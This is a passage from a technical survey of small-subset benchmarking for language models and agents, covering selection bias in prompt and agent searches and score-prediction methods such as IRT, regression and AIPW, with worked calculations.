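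| Standard deviation of true scores | Overstatement of winner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.2 | 0 |
| 1 point | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 points | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 points | 2.6 | 1.2 |

With this much noise, the average regret never exceeds about 1.9 points, whatever the spread between prompts. When the prompts are close together, picking the wrong one loses few points, and when they are far apart, noise rarely keeps the best one from scoring highest. So 100 items are often enough for choosing a prompt, but the winning score can't be used to report how good that prompt is.

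Schneider and colleagues studied the same problem with real prompts. They ran 250 prompts on the 1,319 validation items of GSM8K, using Llama 3 8B, and measured each prompt's error on a separate test set. They then simulated smaller validation sets of 10, 50, 100 and 500 items by drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples of each size. With 10 items, the prompt that scored best could be far from the best on the test set, and this also happened to some extent with 50 and 100. The variance of the scores matched the p(1 − p)/n formula. They report the results only as plots and don't give an average regret for each size.

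Ten items are very few for choosing among 250 prompts. If every prompt were right 70% of the time, an average of about seven would get all ten items right, and the developer could not choose among them. The tests of EASE, an earlier prompt-selection method, scored prompts on as few as 20 validation items. Schneider and colleagues point out that when a prompt chosen this way does worse on the test set, nobody can tell whether the method overfitted to the validation items or the scores were noisy.

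A full validation set doesn't remove the problem either. The prompts that HbBoPs chose had an average normalized error of 0.029 on the validation items and 0.150 on the test items. They were almost the best available on the items that the search had used, and good but clearly not the best on new ones.

### When a search keeps reusing the same items

So far the list of candidates has been fixed, but in an *evolutionary search*, a language model writes new candidates by revising earlier ones that scored well, over many rounds. If the search scores every round on the same subset, it keeps selecting candidates that scored well partly by luck on those items, and the effect of luck accumulates over the rounds.

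Suppose a prompt is right 70% of the time, and each rewrite changes the result on a random 10% of items, turning as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, so no rewrite is a real improvement. A developer scores each rewrite on the same 100 items and keeps it only if it beats the current prompt. The first rewrite raises the expected score by about 1.2 points, because the developer keeps it only if its changes happen to help on those items. Later gains are smaller because fewer wrong answers remain to be turned right. By a rough calculation, the score still reaches 80% after about 15 rewrites, while accuracy on other questions remains 70%.

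Real searches can fit the subset faster than this, because the model that rewrites the prompt often sees which items the last version got wrong. The score on those items can't show whether the model has added a rule that helps everywhere, which is the purpose of showing it the failures, or one that fixes three failed items and nothing else.

Drawing 100 fresh items for every comparison keeps the overstatement from accumulating over rounds. In the example, the higher score in each pair is only about 1.3 points too high, however many rounds came before. But the developer has to run the current prompt on the new items too, which doubles the calls per round from 100 to 200. Comparing scores from different rounds avoids the rerun but is much less precise. The difference between two prompts has a standard error of 6.5 points when they are scored on separate sets of 100 items, against 3.2 points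 on the same set, so separate sets need about four times as many items to match that precision. If the search keeps an archive of 50 earlier prompts, running all of them on 100 new items takes 5,000 calls.

### A small batch as the first gate

GEPA, a system for evolving prompts, screens new candidates on fresh items and picks the winner on a fixed set (*GEPA*, 2025). The search splits its training data into a feedback set and a validation set. In each round, it picks an earlier candidate, runs it on a small random batch from the feedback set, and shows the results to a language model, which rewrites one of the candidate's prompts. The new version then runs on the same batch. If its average score is higher, it joins the pool and runs on the whole validation set. If not, the search discards it. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

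Suppose the batch size, which is adjustable, is three items, each marked right or wrong, and the marks for a new prompt and its parent differ on 20% of items. A new prompt that is truly 5 points better than its parent then scores strictly higher on the batch only 28% of the time, compared with 22% for one that is equally good and 16% for one that is 5 points worse. Requiring a higher score improves the mix of prompts that go on to validation, but it rejects most of the good ones.

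Validation will expose most bad prompts that pass, and each takes only one run on the validation set, but a good prompt that fails is lost unless the model writes a similar one later. The calculation also leaves out the advantage each child has because the model wrote it after seeing the parent's failures on the same items. A child can pass by fixing only those failures. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, therefore treats the batch comparison as a filter on proposals, separate from the validation that follows.

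GEPA uses most of its runs for validation. With the small model Qwen3 8B, the searches needed only 79 to 737 runs on training items to reach their best results, out of thousands in total. *GEPA* leaves smaller or changing validation subsets to future work. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026), which generated several rewrites in parallel, also leaves open how to divide a fixed budget between more proposals and larger batches. Most of its parallel settings did at least as well on held-out tests as generating one rewrite at a time.

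The GEPA paper compares validation and test scores for the finished prompts and reports a smaller gap than earlier work on prompt optimization had. The pool always contains the original prompts, so the prompts the search returns must have scored at least as well on the validation set. But with Qwen3 8B on IFBench, a test of following instructions, the version of GEPA that also combines candidates returned prompts that scored 28.2% on the test set, while the original prompts scored 36.9%. Luck on the validation items or a difference in kind between the validation and test items could explain this. The same version improved on the original prompts on the other five benchmarks.

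MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, normally scores each prompt on the whole validation set. Users can have it score a random subset instead, but Schneider and colleagues warn against this because of the noise. Their experiment with 250 prompts tests subset scoring in general, though they didn't run MIPROv2 with smaller subsets.

### Staged tests for agents that rewrite themselves

Coding agents cost far more to evaluate than prompts, so searches over agents rely more on small subsets. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that revises its own code and tests each new version. One search on SWE-bench Verified produced 80 new agents and cost about $22,000. At the paper's estimate of $350 for 60 tasks, running all 80 on the full 500 tasks would have cost about $233,000.

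Each new agent first runs 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it runs 50 more. If it solves more than 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents so far, it runs another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, an agent that solves more than 40% of 10 tasks goes on to a 50-task set.

The developers based the 40% cut-off, a heuristic, on the noise in their first runs. They tested other parts of the search, such as how it picks parents, by removing or replacing them, but not the gates. If the tasks are a random sample, a binomial calculation gives an agent that can solve 50% of SWE-bench tasks about a 92% chance of solving at least 25 of 60, and an agent that can solve 30% about a 4% chance. The Polyglot gate is much less reliable. The best agent in that search solved 30.7% of the full benchmark, and an agent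 at that level would solve at least five of ten random tasks only 16% of the time.

DGM keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if it fails the gate, and may pick any of them as a parent unless its score is already perfect. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score and falls with the number of working descendants it already has. An agent that scores 50% is about 1.9 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 40% and has the same number of working descendants. A lucky score therefore shifts effort towards the wrong agent but doesn't remove the others.

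In the Polyglot search, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both, 14.0% and 14.2%, so the 50 tasks were not simply easier. The improvement over the original agent was therefore 24 points on the 50 tasks but 16.5 on the full benchmark. A single agent's score could differ by 7 points by chance on 50 tasks, but a drop is what we would expect after picking the highest scorer. The developers also ran the search three times, with an average result of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This consistency is little evidence against selection bias, which raises the winner's score in every run that uses the same small set.

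The chosen agent was still a good choice, since it solved more than twice as many tasks as the original even after the correction. An agent from the SWE-bench search, which had never used Polyglot tasks, solved 28.9% of them. Much of what these searches found therefore carries over to new items. It carried over less well to other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of o3-mini, the Polyglot agent scored 33.3% and the original 32.0%.

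*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) follows much the same staged scheme but uses different items for search and checking. On Polyglot, agents evolve on 10 tasks, and those that solve more than 40% run on 50 other tasks. On SWE-bench, agents that pass a basic check run on 50 tasks, and the top two run on the full benchmark. The 50 separate Polyglot tasks give an unbiased score for any one agent. If the developer uses them to pick the best of several agents, the chosen agent's score on them is also biased, though less than its score on the original 10 would be.

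### A subset chosen to keep candidates in order

A search could also try to find a small set that ranks candidates well from the start. Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, does this for evolutionary searches over prompts. Before the search begins, LEVI runs five deliberately different prompts on every available item and records the scores in a table. It then builds a "proxy benchmark" of 30 or 40 items, adding one at a time. At each step, it chooses the item with the highest value of

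0.5 × R + 0.5 × A − 0.15 × C

where R is the share of prompt pairs that the enlarged subset puts in the same order as the full set, with partial credit for some ties. A measures how much the prompts' scores vary on the chosen items, since an item that every prompt gets right doesn't help to rank them. C is the new item's average correlation with the items already chosen, and subtracting it discourages the search from adding near-duplicates.

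Five prompts make only ten pairs, so many different subsets of 30 or 40 items must order all ten correctly. The choice among those subsets then depends on the other two terms. Those terms also depend on a single run of the five prompts, so the proxy may partly reflect luck in that run's answers.

Tanveer tested the method on a table of 24 prompts by 150 IFBench problems. Each trial used some of the prompts to choose the subset, then measured how well the subset ranked the remaining prompts. The method's Spearman correlation, averaged over 60 random splits of the prompts, reached 0.70 at best. Choosing one representative item from each group of similar items reached 0.40. A third method, which drew items at random and fitted a weight to each, reached only 0.07 because it had at most 15 prompts to learn the weights from. With five prompts and 35 items, the three methods scored about 0.61, 0.31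 and 0.04.

The comparison leaves out the plain average over a random subset, which should do better than either alternative. Suppose all 24 prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. The score on a random 35 of the 150 items would still correlate with the full score at about √(35/150) = 0.48, or 0.47 by Spearman's measure, because the full score includes those 35 items. Any real differences between the prompts would raise the correlation further. LEVI's 0.61 may still beat a random subset, but by much less than the published gaps suggest. If scores are normally distributed, 0.61 means that about 28% of prompt pairs are in the wrong order.

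In full searches on four prompt benchmarks, LEVI averaged 62.0% against GEPA's 61.3%, using 44% as many runs. All of LEVI's lead came from IFBench, where it scored 46.3% against 38.6%. GEPA averaged 1.6 points higher on the other three benchmarks. The two systems also differ in how they store and revise candidates, so the result doesn't show what the proxy contributed.

LEVI's proxy stays fixed during the search, so luck can accumulate as described above. The model that rewrites the prompts is instructed to include specific terms, formats and edge cases from the failures. If those failures come from the proxy items, the prompts will fit them closely. Selection also inflates the scores. By the same calculation as before, the best of 50 equally good prompts would score about 10 points too high on 35 items. LEVI limits these effects by returning to the full set for the late stages of selection.

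### Nested subsets with the benefit of the doubt

CAMI, a system for improving document search, enlarges its subset as it looks for the best candidate. A company might add summaries, paraphrases or likely questions, written by any of several language models, to make its documents easier for a search engine to find. In *CAMI*, Qidwai, Eswaran and colleagues (2026) treat each combination of added texts and models as a candidate. The items are search queries, and the score is recall, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten results.

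CAMI first evaluates candidates on a small set of queries, 20 in the paper's example, then evaluates the promising ones on larger sets that include the earlier queries. It draws each set to cover the topics of the full collection. Scores from 20 queries are still very noisy. If each query is either a hit or a miss, the standard error at 35% recall is about 11 percentage points. Using the same queries for every candidate cancels part of this noise, but differences of a few points remain hard to detect.

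CAMI therefore ranks candidates by their average score plus a multiple of its standard error, much like the optimistic score in UCB-E. When Qidwai and colleagues ranked by the average alone, the rate of promotion to the largest set fell by 90.6% on StatCan, a collection of questions about Canadian statistics, and the final choices were worse. Good candidates with slightly unlucky scores had missed the strict cut-off. CAMI also compares the rankings from consecutive sets. If they agree poorly, it promotes a few candidates that would otherwise have failed.

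After the search, the researchers scored the chosen combinations on all the queries and compared them with the best combination from an exhaustive search. The difference in score directly estimates regret.

| Collection | No added text | CAMI's choice | Best from exhaustive search | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 35.1% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 0.9 |
| Economics | 16.5% | 18.6% | 19.1% | 0.5 |
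| Stack Overflow | 19.8% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 0.0 |
| StatCan | 30.0% | 39.4% | 42.2% | 2.8 |
| NQTables | 80.3% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2.2 |

On every collection, CAMI's choice kept most of the available gain while using 10% to 35% of the resources the exhaustive search needed. These figures cover the whole system, including how it combines successful parts, so they don't show the loss from the nested subsets alone.

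### Scoring the finalists again

Scoring the winner on items that were not used in the search gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. In the example of 50 equally good prompts, the winner would average 76% on the first 100 items and 70% on 100 new ones. The developer should report only the second figure, because pooling all 200 items gives 73%, which is still 3 points too high. On a full 1,000-item benchmark that includes the first 100 items, the winner's score would overstate its accuracy on new questions by only about 0.6 points.

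Choosing again on the new items brings back some bias. If five equally good finalists run on 100 fresh items and the developer picks the one with the highest score, that score is about 3.2 points too high. With 400 items, the excess is 1.6 points. A developer who needs an unbiased final score has to hold back a last set of items and not use it to make any choices.

Splitting a small benchmark into tasks for improving a system and tasks for testing it leaves few for either purpose. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) used 60 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 to improve the software around a model and kept 29 for the final test, running each of those three times. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, the repeats lower the standard error of one version's score from 9.3 points to 6.9. More repeats could not bring it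 below 5.4, because there are only 29 tasks. The paper compares two versions on the same tasks, which reduces the noise, and gives intervals showing how much the difference might change with other tasks of the same kind.

### Keeping several finalists

A fresh score corrects the developer's estimate of the winner but doesn't identify a better candidate that came second. Keeping more than one finalist can. For the 50 prompts whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, picking the top scorer on 100 items gives an average regret of 1.8 points. Running the top two on the whole benchmark and taking the better one reduces the regret to about 1 point, and doing the same with the top five reduces it to less than half a point.

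On a benchmark of 1,000 items, each finalist takes another 900 calls. Keeping a second finalist saves 0.8 points, while keeping three more saves only about another 0.6 in total, for 2,700 calls. How many to keep depends on how many calls a point of accuracy is worth. If the first scores show that the prompts hardly differ, even the second finalist may not be worth the extra calls.

### Shrinking scores toward the average

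A developer who can't afford more items can correct the scores by calculation. *Shrinkage* moves each score toward the average of all the candidates by the share of the variation that is probably luck:

corrected score = average + r × (score − average)

where r is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed ones. The developer can estimate both from the subset. Suppose 50 prompts average 66% on 100 shared items, their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and pairs disagree on 15% of items on average. The observed variance is 25. Luck accounts for about 7.5 of it, half the disagreement rate divided by the number of items, in squared points. That leaves 17.5 for real differences, so r = 17.5/25 = 0.7. A winner at 78% gets a corrected score of 66 + 0.7 × 12 = 74.4%. In the example of equally good prompts, r would come out close to zero, a sign that the scores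 give little reason to prefer any of them.

Shrinkage doesn't change the winner if every candidate has run the same items, because it moves all the scores by the same proportion. It can change the winner when some candidates have run more items than others. Suppose each prompt in the same pool runs on its own random items, and prompt A gets 9 of 10 right while prompt B gets 80 of 100. A's score shrinks from 90% to about 68% and B's from 80% to about 72%, so B moves ahead. Using corrected scores to decide which prompts to drop is riskier, because a prompt that has run few items may be worth testing on more when its true score is uncertain. For this reason, CAMI raises uncertain scores in its early stages instead of shrinking them.

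The correction also assumes that the candidates form one pool with roughly bell-shaped scores. If one candidate were a real breakthrough, such as an agent with a tool that the others lack, the formula would shrink its score too much. The formula also can't correct scores on a subset that a search has used for many rounds. In the example of the useless rewrites, the later prompts all score close to 80% on the 100 items. Their average is as inflated as the winner's score, so shrinking toward it changes almost nothing. Detecting that accuracy is still 70% requires items that the search hasn't used.

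## Choosing informative items and predicting the rest

Shrinkage uses only the scores of the candidates in the current pool. A developer who also has earlier models' marks on every item can use those marks to choose which items to run on a new model and to estimate its marks on the rest. As in the leaderboard study, the earlier models are called source models, and a model that runs only the subset is called a target model.

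Earlier results help because models tend to pass and fail the same items. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) collected the scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that two components explain 90% of the variance. A model that does well in college chemistry, for example, usually does well in high-school chemistry too. Scores on single items are noisier than subject averages, but they also follow patterns.

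Suppose three source models have run a benchmark of 1,000 items, with these results.

| Number of items | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | right | right | right |
| 300 | wrong | right | right |
| 200 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 100 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Full score | 40% | 70% | 90% |

If a new model follows the same pattern, the developer needs only one item from each group. A model that passes the items from the first two groups and fails the other two should score 70%. The last group is the weak point because the table doesn't show how many of those 100 items a model better than Z would solve.

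### Clustering items

Real items don't fall into such neat groups, so the developer has to look for approximate ones. Anchor Points, the method of Rajan Vivek and colleagues, groups items by how confident the source models are in the right answer. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted it to use marks, because many benchmarks don't record confidence. Their version has four steps:

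1. Represent each item by the list of marks that the source models got on it.
2. Sort the items into K clusters with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly moves K centres and assigns each item to the nearest one.
3. Run the target model on the item closest to each centre, called the anchor.
4. Multiply each anchor's mark by its cluster's share of the benchmark and add up the results.

If the target passes an anchor that represents 8% of the items, its estimated score rises by eight percentage points. The estimate is exact if, within each cluster, the target gets every item right or every item wrong. But if it would solve 60% of a cluster, the estimate counts either all of those items as solved or none of them. Picking a random item from the cluster would give the correct score on average, but the anchor is always the item nearest the centre, so the error doesn't average out.

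Large clusters also make the score depend on a few answers. Suppose ten of 50 anchors carry 5% of the weight each and the other 40 carry 1.25% each. Random variation in the model's answers then affects the score as much as it would with 32 equally weighted items.

Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the clusters can be unreliable if they reflect chance patterns among the source models, or if the target model specializes in one field. A medical model may pass a hard medical item and fail the easy history items in the same cluster. Patterns in model performance can also change as developers change how they train models.

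### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from the statistics of human exams. Instead of copying marks from one item to similar ones, it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. In the version that Maia Polo and colleagues used, the probability that a model solves an item is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(αθ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty and α, the discrimination, sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. With α = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 12% at difficulty 3. The formula can also include several abilities, such as mathematics and factual knowledge. Each item then has a separate α for each ability.

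The developer first fits α and β for every item to the source models' marks. The developer then runs the target on the subset and finds the θ that makes the target's marks most likely. With these values, the formula gives the probability of a correct answer on each item outside the subset. The p-IRT estimate of the full score is the sum of these probabilities and the marks the target earned on the subset, divided by the total number of items.

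This can correct for a subset that is easier than the full benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, half with difficulty −1 and half with difficulty 1, and α is 1 for every item. A random subset of 50 contains 35 easy items and 15 hard ones, and the target model gets 33 right, or 66%. The ability that best fits these results is about 0.36, which gives the model an 80% chance on easy items and 34% on hard ones. Its estimated full score is therefore 57%, nine points below its subset score.

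If the formula fits the data badly, the estimate stays wrong however many items the target runs, short of the whole benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore combine p-IRT with the ordinary subset score in an estimate called gp-IRT. For a random subset of n items, the subset score gets a weight of

λ = b²/(b² + σ²/n)

where σ² is the variance of the marks and b is the typical error of the IRT predictions, measured on source models left out of the fit. If σ² is 0.2 and b is 3 points, λ is 0.31 at 100 items and 0.64 at 400. The more items the target has run, the less the estimate relies on the formula.

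The error of about 2% on MMLU with 100 items, mentioned earlier, was measured on models released in the three weeks from December 30, 2023. This tests the method on new models, but not on much stronger ones.

IRT can also help identify which items are worth running. An item with discrimination α gives α²p(1 − p) information about a model's ability, where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is largest when p is 50%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates that items whose difficulty is far from a model's ability contribute little, even if their discrimination is high. With α = 1, a model of ability 3 has a 95% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0, and that item gives less than a fifth as much information as one of difficulty 3. A fixed set that separates weak models well may therefore be much too easy for strong ones.

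### Predicting the full score by regression

Regression skips the individual items and predicts the full score directly from the marks on the subset. Each source model provides one example, made up of its marks x₁ to xₙ on the n subset items and its known full score. The developer looks for an intercept w₀ and a weight wᵢ for each item that minimize

the sum over source models of (full score − w₀ − w₁x₁ − … − wₙxₙ)² + λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

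The first part measures the prediction errors. The second keeps the weights small, because with 50 weights and perhaps 60 source models, an unrestricted fit would mostly capture noise. Statisticians call this method *ridge regression*. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ in gp-IRT.

A simpler version that uses only the subset average shows why regression helps. Suppose the source models' full scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and pairs of models disagree on 30% of items. On 50 random items, a subset score has a standard error of 6.9 points. Part of that error comes from drawing hard or easy items, which affects all the models. Using the source models' scores on the same items to correct for this lowers the error to 5.5 points. The remaining error is random variation specific to the target model. Regression reduces it by shrinking the target's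 score toward the source average, which lowers the error to about 4.0 points.

Regression pulls predictions toward the sources' average by a fixed proportion, in this example keeping 55% of the target's distance from it. For a model that scores six points above that average on the subset, it predicts about 43%, which is reasonable because a six-point lead on 50 items is often partly luck. But for a much better model that scores 65% on the full benchmark, the prediction averages about 54%, or 11 points too low.

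Giving each item its own weight creates another problem. An item that every source model failed gets a weight of zero, because it accounts for none of the differences in their scores. The prediction therefore doesn't change if a stronger target model solves it, and adding more such items to the subset doesn't help.

### Correcting predictions with real marks

*Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW) also uses a prediction, but checks it against the items that the target has run. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, adapted it from other areas of statistics. Here the examples for the regression are items instead of models. For each of the n items in a random subset, the inputs are the source models' marks on that item and the output is the target's mark. The regression in effect learns which source models the target resembles.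 It then predicts the target's mark on every item in the benchmark, and the estimated full score is

subset score + (N − n)/N × (average prediction on items not run − average prediction on items run)

Suppose the target model gets 30 items right out of 50 drawn from a 1,000-item benchmark. Its predicted accuracy averages 66% on those 50 items and 70% on the other 950. That suggests the subset is about four points harder than the rest, so the estimate is 60 + 0.95 × 4 = 63.8%. Using the predictions alone for the missing items would give (30 + 950 × 0.70)/1,000 = 69.5%, even though the target did six points worse than predicted on the items it ran.

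If every prediction were ten points too high, both averages would rise by ten points and the estimate would stay the same. Useless predictions add little error, because the two averages will usually be close on a random subset. PULSE, the method for choosing among models described earlier, corrects its predictions similarly. AIPW isn't exactly unbiased, because the regression is fitted to the same marks that are used to correct its predictions, but its error shrinks toward zero as the subset grows.

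Better predictions give a more precise estimate, because the remaining error comes from differences between the marks and the predictions. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the standard error is about √(1 − ρ²) times that of the plain subset score. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the standard error by 29%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 13%.

### Similar targets and stronger ones

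Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for 83 to 448 models. Eighteen test language and one, ImageNet, tests image recognition. In one experiment, they chose three-quarters of the models at random as sources and used the rest as targets. In another, the sources were the weakest half and the targets were the top 30%, as when a developer evaluates a new model that is better than its predecessors. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

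The table gives the average estimation gap in points.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average on a random subset | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random subset | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Regression that drops most items (lasso) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
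| Items and regression weights optimized together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Filling in missing marks from the main components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points with cluster weights | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the target models resembled the source models, regression on a random subset did better than most of the methods that choose their items. Picking the best of 10,000 subsets reduced the gap by only another 0.2 points. Anchor Points with cluster weights did no better than the plain average. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the source models' scores for prediction, and little from the choice of items.

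For stronger target models, regression on a random subset left a gap almost three times as large as the plain average did, and running 200 items instead of 50 hardly reduced it. The pull toward the source average and the zero weights would cause this. Filling in missing marks from the main components has a similar weakness, since it can only recombine patterns in the source models' results.

IRT did much better than regression because its ability scale has no upper limit. If a target passes most of the difficult items, its estimated ability can rise above that of every source model, which raises its predicted chance of passing the remaining items. The predictions are still unreliable for items that no source model solved, because the data can't show whether such an item is slightly or far too hard for those models. Anchor Points with cluster weights also doesn't pull estimates toward the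 average, but the items that every source model failed have identical results, so they fall into one cluster represented by a single anchor.

Only AIPW beat the plain average on the stronger targets, with a gap of 4.0 points against 4.6. It had a smaller gap on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Its advantage was still much smaller than on similar targets, because weak models' marks are poor predictors of which items a strong model will fail. At 200 items the advantage almost disappeared.

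To check that similarity was the cause, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each target agreed with the source models beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two models that are each right on 70% of items would agree on 58% of them by chance. If they agree on 85%, their agreement is 0.27 above chance out of a possible 0.42, which gives a similarity of 0.64. For nearly every method except the plain average, including AIPW, targets with lower similarity had larger errors. For regression on a random subset, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

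Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random subset twice as large beats every method, even on similar targets. Their averages clearly support this for stronger targets, where the gap was 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 with the best method on 50 items. For similar targets, however, the gap was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.9 with regression on 50. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items also had a lower average error than the plain score on 100, except for the targets least like the sources.

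Even so, doubling the subset is often more practical. Going from 50 to 100 items on a 1,000-item benchmark takes 50 more calls for each target, while running one new source model on the whole benchmark takes 1,000. Regression saves calls only if the source results already exist or the developer has many targets to evaluate.

### A better regression with the same weakness

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved both the prediction and the choice of items. They replaced ordinary ridge regression with *kernel ridge regression*, which can take account of pairs of items. Passing two particular items may say more about a model than the sum of two separate weights would suggest, for example if both need the same rare skill. The method compares the target with each source model through the quantity

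(number of subset items that both got right + 1)²

Squaring the sum accounts for every pair of items without the developer having to list them. The prediction is a weighted sum of these squared sums over the source models.

To choose the items, they used an existing algorithm called *minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR). It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first item is the one whose marks are most informative about the source models' full scores. After that, the algorithm repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of

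information about the full score ÷ average information shared with the items already chosen

Suppose one item has 0.5 units of information about the full score and shares 0.5 units with the items already chosen, while another has 0.4 and shares 0.2. The algorithm divides the first number by the second, which gives ratios of 1 and 2, and adds the item with the higher ratio, even though that item is less informative by itself. The items it chooses tend to be of medium difficulty.

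Bowyer and colleagues mainly tested target models similar to the source models, but they also tested stronger, unseen models in an appendix. There, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the sources came from the weakest half of the models and the targets were the top 30%. The table gives average results for seven benchmarks, using 30 source models and subsets with 10% of the items.

| Method | Error, similar targets | Error, stronger targets | Tau, similar targets | Tau, stronger targets |
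|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Anchor Points with cluster weights | 3.8 | 9.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Plain average on a random subset | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The new method cut the error on similar targets almost in half but more than tripled it on stronger ones. It also put about 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order (a tau of 0.51), twice as many as a plain average over random items did. Taking the sources from the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest half lowered the error only to 7.6 points. AIPW was the best method on the stronger targets, but its lead over the plain average was within the margin of error.

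The new method's errors were far smaller for targets from new developers than for targets that scored higher than the sources. When Bowyer and colleagues left a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the sources and used it as the target, the average error stayed at 1.5 points. Source models can therefore come from other developers, as long as their scores cover the target's likely score. In the main experiments, the researchers deliberately picked sources from across the range of scores.

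They warn against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models, since such a model may pass or fail nearly every chosen item. The predictions were also too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They recommend the method for uses such as tracking a model during training or comparing settings on models that aren't at the frontier.

The results also suggest that choosing items and predicting scores serve different purposes. On the items chosen by mRMR, the plain average ranked similar targets as well as kernel ridge regression did, with a tau of 0.82 for both, so a developer who only needs a ranking can skip the regression. AIPW predicted the scores of similar targets more accurately than the plain average did but ranked them no better, because correcting every score for an easy or hard sample of items doesn't change the order.

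The subsets in these tests were often large. Ten percent of MMLU-Pro is about 1,200 items, while in the leaderboard study described earlier, random subsets did as well as chosen ones at around 250 items. Both results may still hold, because the leaderboard study counted correctly ordered pairs of models and did not test mRMR or regression.

### How many source models are enough

With 15 source models, Bowyer and colleagues found that mRMR did poorly at identifying the informative items and that gp-IRT gave the smallest errors. But IRT also needs enough models to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. In a human exam, thousands of people may answer 50 questions, whereas benchmarks usually have many more items than models.

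In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT, using marks simulated from known abilities and difficulties. The simulations were based on six language model benchmarks and covered 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle large benchmarks, but their rankings and item estimates could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. Real collections of models often form clusters, with many versions of a few popular models and gaps between them.

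Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, found the same instability in real data from 18 frontier models. They fitted an IRT-like model to different groups of 12 models and checked whether the same items came out as similar each time. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.92 across benchmarks and was below 0.7 for many of them. Adding or removing a few models could therefore give a developer quite different clusters.

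Larger collections can support much smaller tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and predicted scores using only 1% to 3% of the questions. Developers can also get more information from a few models by recording more than whether each answer is right. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits IRT to both the models' marks and the probabilities they assign to the answer options. A model that assigns the right option a probability of 51% and one that assigns it 99% both get a mark of 1, though the item is much easier for the second. This method works only when the developer can see those probabilities.

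The source results may also be incomplete. Clustering and regression need every source model's score on the chosen items, but in many collections each model has answered different items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method that converts the text of models' stored answers into numbers and predicts scores from them, even if no two models have answered the same questions.

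### Choosing items without earlier results

A new or private benchmark has no source results at all. The developer can still draw items at random or choose them by their text. Yao and colleagues used a language model to turn each item, together with its answer and marking rules, into a list of numbers, so that they could calculate how similar any two items are. They then looked for the subset A that maximizes

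the sum, over all items i, of the similarity between i and the most similar item in A

This is the *facility location* objective, named after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. Suppose a benchmark has three algebra items with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and one geometry item with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Every item has a similarity of 1 to itself. Picking an algebra item first gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.9. A second algebra item would raise the total by only 0.1, while the geometry item would raise it by 0.9, so the algorithm picks geometry next.

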